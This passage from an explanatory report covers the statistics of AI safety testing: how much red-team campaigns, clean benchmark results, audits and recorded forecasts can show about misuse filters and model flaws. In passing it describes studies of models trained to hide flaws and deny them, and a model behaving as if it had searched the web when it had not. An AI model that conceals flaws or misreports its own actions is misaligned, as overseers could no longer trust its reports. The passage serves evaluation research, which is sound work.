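| 20% | 12 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The larger figure shrinks more because it depended on 8 successes being nearly impossible with an intact filter, and a wrong mix makes that result fairly likely.

Running more attacks with the same mix is inefficient. With 20% doubt, 80 successes in 1,000 attacks would favor a weakened filter by only about 38 to 1. A second team that chose its attackers separately would help more. If that team also had 8 successes in 100 attacks, and its errors were unrelated to the first team's, the combined ratio would be 12 × 12, or about 140 to 1.

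### When both factors changed

A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, and a third may fit better than either. Attempts may have doubled to 2,000 while efficacy fell to 96%, which also predicts 40 incidents. If the evaluator considers all three equally likely before the retest and has no doubt about the mix, the results are:

| Successes in 100 attacks | Weakened filter only | Some of each | Larger threat only |
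|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 34% | 64% |
| 4 | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| 8 | 83% | 16% | 0.4% |

After 2 successes, the probability that only the threat grew is 64%, not 97%. The ratio of 30 to 1 is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the third explanation, under which 2 successes are about half as likely as under the larger threat.

A second kind of measurement can help here. Suppose reviewers read a random 1 in 500 conversations, recognize every attempt, and find 6. They would expect 2 if there were 1,000 attempts, 4 if there were 2,000, and 8 if there were 4,000. On its own, this audit favors a larger threat over a weakened filter by 10 to 1. The retest, with 8 successes and 20% doubt about the mix, favored a weakened filter by 12 to 1. To combine them, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities in each row and divides each product by their total:

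| Explanation | Probability of 8 successes in the retest | Probability of 6 attempts in the audit | Product | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened filter only | 12.6% | 1.2% | 0.15% | 24% |
| Some of each | 3.3% | 10.4% | 0.34% | 55% |
| Larger threat only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 0.13% | 21% |

Between the first and last explanations, the two measurements nearly cancel out. Together they make it most likely that both factors changed.

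The evaluator can add a block-to-success ratio or a holdout result in the same way, after working out how likely the observed result is under each explanation. Multiplying is valid only if the measurements' errors are unrelated. If the same classifier judged the retest and the audit, one blind spot could distort both.

### What a test with no failures can establish

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful output in a test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a clean result is worth. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, one of them half the other, where the harm rate is the share of test prompts that produce a harmful output. If p is the higher rate, a clean result in n independent trials favors the lower rate by:

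**Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n**

For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, Kaur's figures imply these ratios:

| Higher rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Favors the lower rate by 14 to 1 | Favors the lower rate by 7 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Favors the lower rate by 1.3 to 1 | Favors the higher rate by 1.5 to 1 |
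| 1 in 10,000 | Favors the lower rate by 1.03 to 1 | Favors the higher rate by 1.9 to 1 |

In the first row, even one failure is reassuring, because a system that failed 1 time in 100 would fail about five times on average. In the last row, finding no failures provides almost no evidence, because that result is likely at either rate.

The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm:

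| What a clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the lower rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the stated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Favor the lower rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Favor the lower rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

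Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical limit, and every entry in the last column exceeds it. The largest of the eight public test sets in the study has 2,100 items. Such sets can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

The misuse filter in the running example is an easy case because both possible leak rates are high. Zero successes in the 100 retest attacks would favor 98% efficacy over 92% by about 550 to 1.

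#### The rule of three

A test with no failures also sets an upper limit on the harm rate. As with random audits of conversations, the 95% limit after n trials is about 3 / n (the rule of three). This comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the true rate, p. With no failures in 520 trials, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

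Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects seem more common than they are. The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. With no failures in 30 tests, the limit is 10%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

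*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the judge in an AI test detects only half of the harmful outputs, the upper limit in the example doubles to about 1.15%.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real users' queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

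#### A way to need fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that could reduce these numbers for some purposes. Researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful outputs more often. They sample from this altered version, then weight the results to estimate how often the original model would produce the same outputs. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

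That probability is for a given request, so sampling the model's answers more efficiently won't reveal a danger that comes from disguising a request in an unusual way that nobody has put in the test. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have.

### Whether a test can tell good safeguards from bad ones

A test can succeed often and still provide almost no evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose testers get 100 independent tries at each forbidden question, and one success is enough to count. They would succeed on 99.98% of questions against a filter that leaks on 8% of tries, and on 87% against one that leaks on 2%. A success under these rules is only 1.15 times as likely with the weaker filter, whereas a success on a single try is four times as likely.

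What matters is the difference between a test's success rates against weak and strong safeguards. Using Kaur's illustrative rates for a red-team campaign:

| Success against a weak safeguard | Success against a strong safeguard | A failed campaign favors the strong safeguard by | A successful campaign favors the weak safeguard by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
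| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The attack success rate against a weak safeguard is 90% in every row, so a reader can't tell from that figure alone which kind of test a developer ran. One failed campaign of the first kind is stronger evidence than five of the second, which together give 7.6 to 1. It is also as strong as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the harm rates being compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. For rare harms, a more discriminating test is therefore more useful than a larger one.

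#### Why a campaign counts as one trial

In an adaptive campaign, an expert uses the system's response to each attack to plan the next one. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attacks, because the attacks are not independent. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

Suppose an expert fails 92 times, discovers a disguise, and uses it successfully on the last 8 attacks. An evaluator who entered 8 successes in 100 into the formula would conclude, by 196 to 1, that the filter had weakened. But all 8 successes came from one discovery. To weigh that discovery, the evaluator needs to know how often such campaigns succeed against filters of each quality.

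A similar problem arises when testers write many variations on a few attacks. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of variations in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 100 retest attacks came in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 53 independent attacks, and the ratio of 196 to 1 would fall to roughly 16 to 1.

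Developers rarely publish enough information for readers to make this correction. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave 4 harmful results for 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful result, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the nine included the correlation between trials.

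### Positive controls

Testers can find out how often a test succeeds against a bad safeguard by running it on a system they know to be unsafe, which is called a positive control. The developer in the example could weaken a copy of the filter to 92% efficacy and have the testers attack it without knowing which version they face. If about 8 of 100 attacks succeed against the weakened copy and 2 against the filter in use, the testers can tell the two apart. If only 2 succeed against each, the test provides no evidence that the filter in use is sound.

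Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. If patients do equally well on a new drug and an established one, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Many kinds of careless work, such as enrolling patients who don't have the disease, hide real differences, so researchers who hope to find no difference have less incentive to be careful. A developer who hopes for a clean retest is in a similar position, because inexperienced or hurried testers will find fewer ways past the filter.

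*CleanScore* (2026) introduces a method for auditing AI benchmarks and measures its sensitivity by planting known effects in simulated audits. In one setting with 100 audited items, the audit never detected a planted advantage of up to ten percentage points, and it detected a twenty-point advantage only 4% of the time. A negative result from such an audit would be very weak evidence that no advantage exists.

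In *AuditBench*, the most extensive test of this kind in AI safety, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden flaws, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the flaw. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

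These rates limit how reassuring a clean audit can be. If an auditor misses 64.5% of flawed models, a clean result favors a sound model over a flawed one by at most 1 / 0.645, or 1.6 to 1, even if the auditor never raises a false alarm. With the best tool, the limit is 2.4 to 1.

Results also depend on how researchers build the control model. The best tool found the flaw in over 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned it from examples of the behavior. An evaluator who used only the first kind of control would overestimate how well the audit detects flaws. The evaluator would make the same error if the audited model behaved well because it recognized the test, but the control model did not recognize it.

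*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends building such deliberately flawed models and suggests that outsiders could use them to check a company's internal methods. Kaur finds that companies routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them.

### Prior beliefs

The odds before the evidence also matter, and people with different interests may choose them differently. A developer may be inclined to blame the threat, since a weakened filter would be its own responsibility. Critics who already distrust the company may be inclined to blame the safeguard. Suppose each side starts at 20 to 1 in favor of its preferred explanation, and both accept a 20% chance that the testers got the mix wrong:

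| | Probability of a weakened filter before the retest | After 8 successes | After 2 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Critic | 95% | 99.6% | 60% |

Each side still prefers its original explanation after a result that counts against it, though neither has miscalculated. If both had accepted the attacker mix as correct, 8 successes would have raised the developer's probability of a weakened filter to 91%. Agreeing on the mix before the retest would help settle the dispute even if neither side changed its starting odds.

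The two sides may also be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on the cause. Suppose that leaving a weakened filter in place would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary repair. The developer should repair the filter unless the odds that it is sound are better than 10 to 1. For someone who starts at even odds, 2 successes in the retest would raise the odds that the filter is sound to 13 to 1, just enough to leave it alone. Kaur uses the same reasoning to set the standard for a clean test. A regulator who starts at even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1.

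### Forecasts recorded before deployment

A developer can make starting odds harder to dispute by recording its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasts should include ranges, because these show which assumption was less certain. For example, a developer might forecast 1,000 attempts (90% range 250 to 4,000) and a leak rate of 2% (90% range 1% to 4%). The first range extends a factor of 4 in each direction and the second a factor of 2, so the developer was less certain about the number of attempts.

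If forecast errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most likely explanation for 40 incidents is that attempts tripled to about 3,000 and the leak rate rose to 2.6%. Most of the error is in the forecast of attempts because the developer was less certain about attempts than about the filter. If the developer had been less certain about the filter, most of the error would have been in the leak rate. An evaluator could start from these estimates and update them with a retest.

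#### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give a detailed example of recorded forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. To predict how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use, they took conversations between users and an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the bad responses. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared them with real use from 7 to 21 days after release.

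The forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but 35.2 occurred, 21 times as many.

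To find out whether the test or the users had caused the errors, they then repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. Since the conversations now matched, any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Retesting a stored copy of a misuse filter on recent attacks serves a similar purpose.

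The forecasts are about how a model responds to its users, most of whom are not attackers, so the study doesn't show that anyone can forecast the number of misuse attempts. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

#### Making the record credible

*BMMS* (2026) distinguishes a stated prediction from a registration, which is a timestamped record that outsiders can check for later changes. The study's predictions were in its analysis code before the relevant runs, but by its own account this doesn't qualify as registration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, covers whether developers publicly registered their plans, including how they would select tasks, before building a test.

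A developer may have good reasons to amend a forecast. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. They later found two errors in the figures they were comparing with the forecasts. Correcting these errors made their method look worse, and they state that the final result should not count as confirming their hypothesis. Because they published all three versions, readers can see how much each change mattered.

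Recording forecasts also gives developers an incentive to exaggerate the danger. If the developer had forecast 5,000 attempts and 50 incidents, 40 incidents would look like a success. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* considers a similar problem in a proposal for regulators to test how well developers can predict their own models. Penalizing developers more heavily for underestimating danger would encourage them to overestimate it. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalizing developers who repeatedly overestimate.

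AISI already advises developers to write down the threat actors and assumptions behind their safeguards. To let an evaluator weigh a failed safeguard against a larger threat, the record should also include:

- what counts as one attempt and one incident
- the expected number of attempts by each type of attacker, with a range
- the share of those attempts that would succeed with no safeguard
- the safeguard's expected efficacy against each type, with a range
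- the expected amount of use, and the share of incidents that investigators expect to find within a fixed period
- the number of independent trials behind each efficacy figure, how similar the attacks were, and the results of positive controls
- the exact version of the safeguard, with a stored copy and a sample of the attacks used to test it
- which retest results would favor each explanation, and what the developer would do in response
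- the date and reason for every later change, and whether the people who made it had seen any outcomes
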